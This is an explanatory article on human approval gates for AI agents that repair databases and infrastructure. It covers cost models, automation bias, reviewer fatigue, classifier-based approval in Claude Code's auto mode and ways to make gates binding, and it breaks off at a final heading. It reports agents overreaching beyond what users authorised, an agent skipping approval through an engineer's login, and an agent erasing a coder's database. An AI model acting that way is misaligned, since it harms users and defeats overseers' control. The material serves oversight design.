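# Human approval of automated repairs: when an exception is justified and how approval gates fail

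## What approval gates, overruling and exceptions are

An approval gate is a point at which an automated system must stop until an authorised person, the approver, allows or refuses a proposed action. Organisations use gates where software repairs other software, machines or infrastructure, because a repair changes a working system and a bad one can do more damage than the original fault. In some fields the law also requires human oversight. A supervisor, who has authority over the gate itself, can grant an exception, which is permission for one case to go ahead without a check that the rules require. Every request adds a wait, which is useful only when the approver stops a harmful repair. A gate's value therefore depends largely on how often approvers do stop one, and on how the organisation handles cases where waiting is itself dangerous.

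### What automated maintenance covers

The simplest kind of automated repair is a restart script, a small program that checks every few seconds whether a service, such as a web server, still responds, and restarts it if it does not. The script does not diagnose the failure. An engineer wrote the rule in advance, and nobody approves individual restarts. This is usually fine, although a restart can destroy the evidence of why the service failed.

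Factories, power stations and railways use systems that read vibration, temperature or oil sensors, estimate when a part will fail and schedule its replacement. A technician still does the work, so there is a pause before the repair while someone accepts the work order, finds the part and stops the machine.

AI agents remove that pause. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey agents that run computer networks and cloud services. They define an agent as a system that keeps track of its state across several steps, selects tools and carries out a plan, possibly with human approval at some stages. The lowest level of system is an assistant that only retrieves and summarises information, followed by an analyst that diagnoses faults, a planner with limited power to make changes, and a controller that changes the system and continuously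 verifies the results. They define each level by its read-only tools, its tools that can make changes, and the gates that the agent cannot bypass. They treat drafting a change and applying it as separate powers, with an approval gate between them.

In research gathered by August 2026, Bilal and colleagues found 13 operational systems that had been evaluated. One was a read-only assistant, seven were analysts, and five proposed changes or executed them within narrow bounds. None showed broad closed-loop control with independent assurance, and none had been tested on the whole process of proposing a change, independently verifying it, executing it and undoing it. Companies also run agents that they describe only in engineering reports, or not at all, so these counts reflect the public evidence better than they reflect what is in use.

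### One request, from detection to record

In an example with invented round figures, a company's AI agent looks after its databases and proposes 200 repairs a month. Four of these (2%) are harmful, and each harmful repair causes an average loss of $100,000 if it goes ahead. Approval takes 10 minutes, and downtime normally costs $100 a minute.

Suppose customers' orders start to time out one night. Monitoring software raises an alarm when response times cross a limit, and the agent then diagnoses the fault. Bilal and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a service that has slowed down after a routine software release. It looks up recent changes and the service's owner, then runs a few queries on logs and measurements, chosen to tell the possible causes apart. In this case, the database agent traces the delay to a damaged index, the structure that lets a database find records quickly.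 To repair it, the agent proposes a specific command to rebuild that index on that database.

Automatic checks can reject some proposals, such as those that break a written policy. For the rest, the agent stops at the gate while the approver reads the request and allows it, refuses it, or sends it back with a correction. The database is down during this wait, and ten minutes of waiting costs $1,000.

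If the approver allows the repair, the agent executes it. A cautious set-up applies the change to a small part of the system first and reverses it automatically if the measurements get worse. The last step is to keep a record, which should include the evidence the agent collected, the exact proposal, the approver's name, the decision and the result. Without it, nobody can later work out whether a bad outcome came from the diagnosis, the decision or the execution.

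Over a month, the four harmful repairs cost $400,000 if there is no gate. If every repair needs approval, waiting costs 200 × $1,000, or $200,000, assuming the database is down during every wait. Approvers also spend 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, on requests. The benefit depends on the detection rate, which is the share of harmful proposals that the approver refuses. If that rate is zero, the company loses the $400,000 as well as the $200,000. The rate is close to zero when an approver rubber-stamps requests, which means approving them without an examination that could have led to refusal. The records of these approvals can look exactly like the records of careful ones.

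### Before the act, after it, or on a warning sign

An approval gate before every repair is only one way to involve a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common patterns in the software that surrounds AI agents. With prior approval, the agent pauses at each potentially consequential step and asks for confirmation. With later review, the agent acts, and a person inspects the result before the agent commits it or continues. With escalation, the agent works alone until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then stops for a person.

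Review after the act would spare the database company its $1,000 waits. It suits repairs that someone can undo. If the agent deletes the only copy of a table, a later reviewer can do little beyond explaining the loss. With escalation, most requests never reach a person, so catching mistakes depends entirely on the signal that triggers review. If that signal is the agent's own confidence, no one reviews a mistake the agent is confident about.

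An organisation can use different patterns for different tasks. Zhou and colleagues treat the degree of autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task, tool and company policy. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has modes that range from fully autonomous work to user approval of every tool call. A standing rule is a decision made in advance to allow, refuse or ask about a whole class of actions, such as "always ask before deleting data" or "never ask before restarting the test server".

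### Two powers under the word "override"

Operators use "override" for two different acts. One is overruling, which means deciding against the automated system's recommendation while the gate stays in force. The approver who looks at the index rebuild and refuses it has overruled the agent. The other is granting an exception, where the company follows the agent's recommendation without the usual examination. The supervisor grants an exception by letting the rebuild run at once because the outage is unusually expensive.

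Overruling replaces the machine's judgement with a person's, while an exception lets the machine's proposal go ahead without a person's check. The two also need different justifications. Someone who overrules needs grounds for thinking the recommendation is wrong. Someone who grants an exception may have no view on the recommendation, but has to show that waiting is worse than the risk of going ahead unchecked. A monthly report of "ten overrides" is useless if it covers both, since it could mean ten refusals or ten repairs that nobody examined.

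An exception is permission to skip the approval gate in a single case. Permission for all index rebuilds to skip the gate is a standing rule, even if people call it an exception. An engineer who skips the gate without permission has broken the rules.

People with the authority to overrule an automated system can do so only if its design lets them. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya. While the crew were trying to land, the copilot accidentally engaged a mode that made the autopilot climb away from the runway. The autopilot's design at the time did not let pilots override it by pushing against it with the controls. The aircraft pitched up almost to vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

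### Levels of automation, consent and exception

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, is the source of the usual vocabulary for how much a machine may do alone. Later writers condensed it into a list of ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5, which is an approval gate, it carries out that suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action. At level 7, which is close to review after the act, the computer acts and then reports. At level 10 it acts without involving the person.

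The list is useful, but people have applied it too broadly. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) note in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the title of the original three-page table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". A level therefore describes one decision rather than a whole system. The database agent, for example, may read logs without approval but need it to rebuild an index. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a true ranking. A computer that filters the options it gathers may in effect make the choice if the person has no other source, even though gathering options seems to involve less power than selecting among them. Similarly, an approver who sees only the evidence that the agent selected can formally veto a repair but has little basis for deciding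 whether to do so.

The original table listed "approve action" as a human function of its own, separate from selecting the action and starting it. Aviation researchers built a distinction around that function. Under management by consent, the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees; the Airbus A320, for example, will not begin a programmed descent from cruising height until the pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the automation acts on its own unless the pilot objects. (The "exception" in that phrase is the pilot's objection. It has nothing to do with permission to skip a check.)

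In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, in which the automation needs the pilot's approval to act. They mostly gave control as their reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception under time pressure or a heavy workload and for less critical tasks. But preferring management by consent doesn't mean that pilots perform well with it. In the simulated descents of *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, the 30 pilots often failed to notice conflicts in the actions the automation proposed.

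### Why checking a machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why such failures are to be expected. She wrote about process plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving them to monitor the machine and do the tasks that proved too difficult to automate. But the skills for taking over fade without practice, and so does the knowledge needed for diagnosis, because people recall best what they use often. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state, but someone called to an automated plant in an emergency has no such preparation.

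Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argued that operators have "an impossible task" when they must monitor a computer that makes decisions because it is faster and takes in more data than a person. They cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly, so they can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, using the human judgement that the designers had already found inadequate.

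Unlike Bainbridge's operator, an approver does not have to watch a quiet screen, because each request prompts them to make a decision. Some proposals are also much easier to check than to devise, as when an engineer can try the index rebuild on a copy of the database first. But the problem of knowledge remains. An approver who has not repaired a database by hand for a year, and who has ten minutes in the middle of the night, is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator. Designers of gates could directly adopt her conclusion that if a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

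Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the ways people's reliance on automation goes right or wrong. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard to the effect on the people who work with it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of misuse and one of disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automatic navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

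Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which make up a larger share of warnings when the problem being detected is rare. In the database example, suppose a warning tool marks all four harmful proposals each month and one in ten of the 196 harmless ones. The approver then sees about 24 warnings, about 20 of them false, and may well stop reading them.

Misuse at a gate is mostly automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when there is no warning, instead of checking. It produces two types of error. A commission error is a wrong action taken on the machine's advice. A Delta Air Lines DC-9 struck a sea wall short of the runway at Boston in very poor visibility, probably because its crew followed computed steering commands from an instrument set to the wrong mode without cross-checking them enough. An omission error is a failure to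 act because the machine gave no warning. Olson uses these terms more broadly, for any wrong control action and any failure to intervene, and reports that cockpit automation has made wrong actions rarer and failures to intervene more common.

At the database company, engineers make a commission error when they approve one of the four harmful repairs because the agent recommended it. They make an omission error when the agent reports that a failing database is healthy and they believe the report, so no repair request arrives. A gate cannot prevent the omission error because it covers only what the agent proposes, and the detection rate does not include the resulting loss.

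## Choosing which automated actions must wait for approval

Waiting for approval delays repairs, so an organisation has to choose which actions are worth holding up. The choice depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the action, how far the damage would spread if it went wrong, and how soon the damage would occur.

### Reversibility, reach and time until harm

Reversibility comes in degrees. An engineer can restore a changed setting in seconds if somebody recorded the old value. A bad index rebuild is harder to reverse, because the database may be slow or locked until a second rebuild finishes. A deleted orders table can be restored only from a backup, which won't include orders placed after it ran. Nobody can unsend an email to customers. An untested undo procedure is a weak reason to let an action run without approval.

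Reach is the number of machines, customers and other systems that a mistake would affect. The same command can be trivial on a test server and serious on the database that takes orders, so a standing rule about "restarts" is too broad unless it also names the target. The agent is a poor source for information about reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists honest mistakes about reach as one cause of dangerous actions, such as when the agent assumes that only a test uses a shared resource. Looking up the target in the company's own inventory is safer than relying on the agent's account.

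Review after an action can replace approval beforehand only if there is enough time to catch the problem before it does serious harm. If a bad setting gradually slows a database over an afternoon, an alarm can catch it and a script can reverse it. A deletion does its harm immediately. Slow harm can also go unnoticed until it is too late. If the agent shortens how long the company keeps backups, nothing seems wrong until an engineer needs an old backup months later and finds that it no longer exists.

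For the database company, the sorting might look like this:

| Proposed action | Can someone undo it? | Reach of a mistake | Time until harm | Standing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one of several identical read-only copies | Yes, in seconds | One copy | Seconds | Allow |
| Rebuild an index on the live orders database | Yes, but slowly | Every customer placing an order | Minutes | Ask |
| Shorten the storage period for backups | Only until old backups expire | Any later recovery | Weeks or months | Ask |
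| Delete the only copy of a table | No | Everyone who uses the data | None | Refuse |

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, sort actions by reversibility and impact, and apply the resulting rules in a fixed order. Rules that forbid an action come first and override all others, followed by rules that allow one. If no rule covers an action, it goes to a person, so unforeseen actions get human review by default. Huang and Zhou also point out that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain.

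One of their design exercises concerns a telecom operator that has five minutes to deal with each network alert. The agent may repair the two lowest-priority classes of alert without approval and must escalate the two highest. This common arrangement sorts alerts by how serious the fault is, not by how dangerous the repair is. A restart may be a safe response to a severe outage, while an agent may respond to a minor fault by rewriting the routing of the whole network. Sorting by alert priority also holds up repairs in the cases where delay does the most harm.

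### When a gate pays for itself

Some actions are easy to sort by inspection. For the rest, it helps to compare what an organisation loses with and without the gate.

Let p be the chance that a proposal is harmful and H the loss if a harmful one goes ahead. Without a gate, the expected loss per proposal is p·H. With a gate, the approver refuses a share d of the harmful proposals (the detection rate), so a loss of p·(1 − d)·H remains. The organisation also pays c for the approver's time and t·L for the delay, where t is the length of the wait and L is the loss per minute of waiting. Approvers make mistakes in the other direction too. Sound repairs make up 1 − p of the proposals, and if approvers wrongly refuse a share f of them at a cost of B each, that adds (1 − p)·f·B. The gate is worth having when the total with it is smaller than the total without it:

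p·H > p·(1 − d)·H + c + t·L + (1 − p)·f·B

Subtracting p·(1 − d)·H from both sides leaves the rule:

**p·d·H > c + t·L + (1 − p)·f·B**

The left side is the loss that the approver prevents, and the right side is the price of preventing it.

At the database company, 2% of proposals are harmful, and each harmful one costs $100,000. Suppose approvers catch 70% of the harmful proposals and never refuse a sound repair, and each review costs $100 in the approver's time, including the interruption to other work. The gate prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $100,000, or $1,400, in losses per request. It costs $100 plus ten minutes of downtime at $100 a minute, or $1,100. The company saves an average of $300 per request, or $60,000 over a month of 200 requests.

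That margin is thin, because the gate breaks even at a detection rate of 55%, where d × $2,000 equals $1,100. At 50%, the company would lose $100 per request. The gate would also lose money if detection stayed at 70% but the agent improved enough to bring the harmful share below about 1.6%, which is only slightly under the present 2%.

Most of the cost of a review is downtime. If the agent proposes a preventive repair while the database is still working, waiting adds no cost, so a review costs only $100 and the gate breaks even at a detection rate of just 5%. The delay is therefore the first thing to reduce. Cutting the wait from ten minutes to five would lower the break-even detection rate to 30%, provided that hurrying doesn't make approvers miss more bad repairs.

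Wrong refusals can quickly cancel the gain. If each one leaves the database down for another 30 minutes, B is $3,000. Refusing one sound repair in ten then costs 0.98 × 0.1 × $3,000, or $294 per request, nearly all of the $300 gain.

H should be the extra loss from a harmful repair compared with refusing it and finding another one, because a refusal leaves the database broken. H is also an average, which makes it a poor guide to a loss that the company could not survive. If one kind of action could destroy all the customer records, a very small p does not make it acceptable, and an outright ban is safer than any calculation.

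### The cost of treating every action alike

The $300 is an average over all 200 requests, which may include a group that should not need approval. Suppose the company's records showed that 150 of the requests were restarts and similar routine repairs, with one harmful case a month costing $10,000. The other 50 were rebuilds, changes to settings and deletions, with three harmful cases a month costing $130,000 each. The totals are the same as before, but reviewing a routine repair costs $1,100 and prevents only about $47 of loss, so gating that group loses the company $158,000 a month. Reviewing one of the other 50 prevents $5,460 of loss, so gating them gains $218,000 a month. Gating all 200 gains only $60,000 because the loss on routine repairs offsets most of the gain on the others.

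Software companies debated approval for human-written changes well before agents arrived. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), from a Google research programme that surveys people who build and run software, compared formal and lightweight approval. Respondents whose organisations required an external body, such as a change advisory board, or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The data supported one explanation of how formal approval might do harm: extra approvals slow releases, so teams release larger batches less often, and larger batches carry more risk.

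These are associations in a survey, and the causation could partly run the other way. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, which would make heavy approval common among poor performers even if it did no damage. Its conclusion that more approval makes things worse is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The finding is also consistent with having a second person review changes. DORA recommended this, with a reviewer from the same team and automated tests to catch what they can.

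The programme's current guidance, DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 survey. It lists "treating all changes equally" as a common mistake, because reviewers then have no time for the changes that need concentration, and it advises teams to flag high-risk changes early. AI has since made the volume of changes a more pressing problem. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarised that year's research as finding that AI raises throughput but often reduces stability. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) includes testing and change approval among the processes that have to scale up as developers generate code faster, because otherwise the new code waits for manual security reviews and the time saved in writing it is lost.

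Meta went further and removed the human reviewer from many low-risk changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year while the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Meta's system, RADAR, sorts changes by source before checking their content. If a fixed program makes the change, such as a mechanical renaming, people approve the program once and its changes need no individual review. An AI system's output varies, so each of its changes has to pass separately.

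Meta's coding agent works from runbooks, which are prewritten instructions for one type of change. A runbook is eligible to skip approval only if, over the previous 60 days, it caused no production incidents, had few changes reversed or rejected, and completed enough changes to judge its record. Two runbooks that make identical changes can therefore be treated differently. A statistical model then scores the risk of each change. Changes from trusted runbooks qualify if they fall in the safest 50%, those from other AI sources if they fall in the safest 20%, and those from human authors, by default, only if they fall in the safest 5%. A language model also reads the code and refers any change with a sign of risk to a human reviewer. AI-written changes that pass go ahead after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

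By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and completed more than 331,000. Engineers reversed its changes a third as often as other changes, and production incidents occurred a fiftieth as often. But RADAR picks out the safest changes, which should fail less often whoever reviews them, so the comparison does not show how many failures human reviewers would have caught in the same changes. Adams and colleagues also relaxed the risk threshold for part of the rollout, from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, but they report safety figures only for the whole period, so the effect of that step is unclear. The rollout does show that a large company can sort 25,000 changes a day by risk.

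The risk score was first used to choose which changes to hold back. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes it as an adjustable control that lets engineers hold the riskiest X% of changes to try to catch a much larger Y% of severe faults. Meta held 50% during busy periods such as Black Friday. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. With a score that good, the database company would send an approver 20 requests a month, including 2.4 of the four harmful ones. If the approver caught 70% of those, the gate would prevent $168,000 of loss at a cost of $22,000, for a net gain of $146,000, compared with $60,000 if every request needed approval.

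The obvious inputs to a risk score may predict risk poorly. Researchers at Amazon Prime Video wanted an alternative to freezing all software changes during live events. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), their best model found 83% of risky changes on average across two datasets. The number of lines added or deleted was a noisy predictor, and the structural complexity of the code was a much stronger one. This suggests that a database repair shouldn't count as safe just because the command is short, since a short command can delete a whole table.

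### Why more requests can mean less safety

So far the detection rate has been fixed, but in practice it probably falls as the approver gets more requests, because attention is limited. If so, each unnecessary request takes ten minutes and also makes the approver worse at judging the others.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this effect. A guard, meaning a program that decides which actions need a person, gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of requests reviewed so far:

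r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s·max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to request C, the reviewer's capacity. With each further request, reliability falls by s until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan set s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2, so a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches 60% of dangerous actions at request 45 and only 20% from request 65 onwards.

A dangerous action can get through if the guard allows it without review, or if the guard escalates it to a reviewer who is too tired to notice the danger. Escalating more actions reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second. Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them chosen to be ambiguous or deceptive. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while escalating everything let through 57%. With a capacity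 of 50, the share of dangerous actions that got through fell to 22% under the best policy and 39% when everything was escalated.

Turan assumed the shape of the decline from fatigue rather than measuring it in people, and says openly that the conclusion follows from that assumption. The result depends heavily on it. In a separate calculation without fatigue, Turan set a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 50 for a missed catastrophe, and the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything. The model also leaves out rest. The database company's 200 requests average fewer than seven a day, and an approver with a capacity of 25 who recovers overnight would never tire at that rate, but the same 200 requests in one afternoon would exhaust anyone. About two-thirds of Turan's test actions were dangerous, compared with 2% at the company. The percentages are therefore not forecasts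 for a real gate, but the direction of the effect is plausible, and that is enough to change the calculation.

For the company with 150 routine requests and 50 riskier ones, gating the routine group already cost $158,000 a month. If the extra load also reduced detection among the other 50 from 70% to 60%, the company would lose another $39,000 a month (10% of $390,000). Gating everything would then yield a net gain of $21,000 a month instead of $60,000, before counting any decline in detection among the routine requests.

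Another problem for the model is that people may disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as three different reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one compliance-minded. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Human engineers might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers did. But if two approvers at the same company would differ that much, the company's detection rate depends on who is on duty, and it would do better to decide in advance how to treat the disputed classes of action.

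### Approving each action, screening, or standing rules

Standing rules let people decide in advance which classes of action need approval, but one experiment suggests that people make little use of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry in August 2026 and had them supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan called overreach, went beyond those tasks, such as reading the person's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

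The 113 participants worked under three designs. One group approved or refused every action. The second had an automated screen, for which a language model had decided beforehand which actions to allow and which to show the participant. The third wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

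| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 s |
| Automated screening | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 s |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 s |

After adjustment for the order and type of action, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between standing rules and automated screening was 14.5 points, but was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants with standing rules saw fewer prompts than those who had to approve each action, but did not reliably save time because writing the rules took time.

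The standing rules did poorly because most of them left the decision to a prompt, where participants approved most of the overreach. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask". Prompts appeared for 199 of the 245 overreach actions, and participants approved 133 of those 199, or 67%. The approval rate for overreach was 40% in the group that judged every action and 46% in the group with automated screening. Only 15 overreach actions ran because of an "allow" rule, so nearly all of the shortfall arose at the prompts. If participants with standing rules had approved overreach at the 40% rate, their design would have blocked about 61% of it, slightly more than the design that required approval of each action.

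It is less certain why they approved so much, and Yan did not ask for reasons. Having chosen "ask", they may have felt that they had already made the important decision. There is also a selection effect, since those who most disliked an action could ban it with "never" and so were never prompted about it. Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the day's tasks, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

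People in the group with automated screening saw all seven overreach actions and were spared eight harmless prompts, yet they blocked slightly less overreach than the first group. Removing prompts therefore does not guarantee better judgement on those that remain. This result does not refute Turan on fatigue, because 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

The experiment's recruitment is a weakness, because Yan assigned only the first participants at random and later recruited people just for the standing-rules group, to bring its size closer to the others'. Only 16 of the 94 participants from the random phase had standing rules, but those 16 blocked 25 points less overreach than the people who approved each action, so the later recruits did not create the effect. The actions also had no real consequences, and overreach is only a rough stand-in for harm.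 In the first group, 30 of 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, perhaps because they welcomed it. Engineers at a company might also write better rules than members of the public given four broad categories.

The database company should count its "ask" rules, because a policy that consists mainly of "always ask before…" still requires approval of each action and adds paperwork. Narrower rules can often remove the need to ask, for instance by allowing rebuilds of indexes below a certain size and refusing any deletion on the live database.

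Each action also has to be matched to a rule, and software that does this makes mistakes. In a technical test separate from the experiment, Yan used a language model to sort tools into categories by their names and descriptions. Under a "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule covered. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this to 11% but caused more unnecessary prompts. The model made the remaining errors confidently.

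### An automated approver in use

Yan's automated screen chose which actions to show to a person. Claude Code's auto mode makes most of the approval decisions itself. Anthropic built it because people stop paying close attention to frequent approval prompts, and users were accepting 93% of them.

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, based mostly on whether they can be reversed and how far their effects reach. The first tier covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and whatever the user has chosen to always allow. When auto mode starts, however, Claude Code drops the user's broadest permissions, such as unrestricted command-line access, because they would let the most damaging commands through unexamined. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project, which also go ahead because the user can inspect and reverse them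 through version control. Only the third tier, which includes command-line instructions, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, a second stage reviews the same action with step-by-step reasoning. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and brings in a person.

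Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had been overeager, meaning it did more than the user had authorised. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. With the second stage added, the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions but missed 17% of the overeager ones. In the cost rule, the second stage lowered f by a factor of about 20 but also lowered d. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company, the full system missed 5.7%.

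The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine cases out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also omits mistakes that nobody noticed, since the cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

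An automated approver costs almost nothing per request and causes little delay, so the right side of the cost rule is close to zero and the gate is worth having even when harm is rare. It is harder to decide which requests a person should still review afterwards. Suppose the database company put a classifier in front of its human approver, and these error rates carried over from programming to databases. The share of harmful proposals would fall from 2% to about 0.35% among those that passed. An approver who caught 70% of the remaining harmful proposals would prevent about $240 of loss per request, far less than the $1,100 that the review costs. The benefit could be even smaller, because a case ambiguous enough to mislead the classifier may mislead the approver too.

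Waiting for approval is worthwhile when the possible loss is large enough. If an action could cost $1 million, with the same chance of harm, the approver would prevent about $2,400 in losses per request on average. Anthropic gives similar advice about its own product. It recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but warns against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

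## Deciding who may approve and making the gate binding

The detection rate depends on who the approver is and whether the agent has to wait for approval. Even if a company's policy names an approver, the gate does not work if that person cannot judge the request, is afraid to refuse it, or never receives it.

### What an approver needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses four conditions for effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The person overseeing the system needs a way to intervene, the information to evaluate its decisions, the freedom to override them, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing risk. The EDPS has in mind decisions about people, such as who gets benefits or credit, but the conditions apply to repairs with little change.

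Approvers need to know the particular system being repaired. At the database company, they must be able to read the rebuild command and know which services depend on that index. A good network engineer may lack this knowledge. The EDPS recommends training people on cases where the automated system was wrong, so the company could have new approvers study past harmful repairs. The company also needs to tell approvers when they should step in, since people often don't know whether they may challenge a recommendation.

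The approver also needs time free of other work and access to evidence the agent did not select. If the approver spends eight of ten minutes of downtime on another incident, only two remain for checking the repair.

An independent approver is not responsible for getting the repair done. The engineer who asked the agent to fix the fault is a poor choice because they want the outage to end. Moving the decision to another team may not help if managers judge both teams on downtime. In Robodebt, an Australian system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

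Approvers may have formal authority to refuse a repair but be unable to use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. At a repair gate, if nobody else can fix the database at 3 a.m., a refusal just prolongs the outage. Since 98% of proposals are sound, an approver who is blamed for every extra minute of downtime has good reason to approve everything.

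### Enforcing the gate outside the agent

The easiest gate to build is an instruction telling the agent to ask before it changes anything, or a setting in the agent's own software. Such a gate works only while the agent follows the instruction and nobody changes the setting. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, called AI guardrails "suggestions rather than hard boundaries". A hard boundary belongs in the system the agent acts on. For example, a database should reject the agent's command because the agent's account lacks permission to run it.

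Many agents have no account of their own and run on an engineer's computer under the engineer's login. If the engineer is allowed to rebuild an index, the database will run that command whether the engineer or the agent sent it, because it can't distinguish between them. If the company requires a second person's approval but the engineer's account can technically skip that step, the agent can skip it too, without trying to evade anything. The agent may do so whenever it looks like the shortest route to a fix, even if the engineer might have done so only twice a year and with great care.

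*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes what happened when Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish what was live from what was safe to delete, and it erased the site's network, services and database. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. He later wrote that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

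Bilal and colleagues' separation between drafting a change and applying it suggests a way to make the gate binding. At the database company it could work like this:

1. The agent has its own account, which can read logs and submit proposals but cannot change the live database.
2. A separate program, the executor, holds the only routine login that can make changes.
3. The agent submits the exact command and its target, and the approver decides through an account that the agent cannot use.
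4. The executor checks that the approval covers that command and that target, has not expired, and came from someone other than the requester. Only then does it run the command.

Without the match in step 4, an agent with a general approval to "fix the orders database" could replace a rebuild with a deletion. If the approval service is down, the executor should refuse to act, so the company needs a separate route for emergencies and must decide in advance who may authorise its use. The agent must also be unable to edit the approval rules or give itself a new role.

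This arrangement takes some engineering work, and it can still be bypassed. Engineers who keep their own logins with broad access can start an agent under them, and agents can come across passwords stored in files. One easy test is to send a harmless change from the agent's environment without approval. If the database accepts it, the agent can make changes without going through the gate.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

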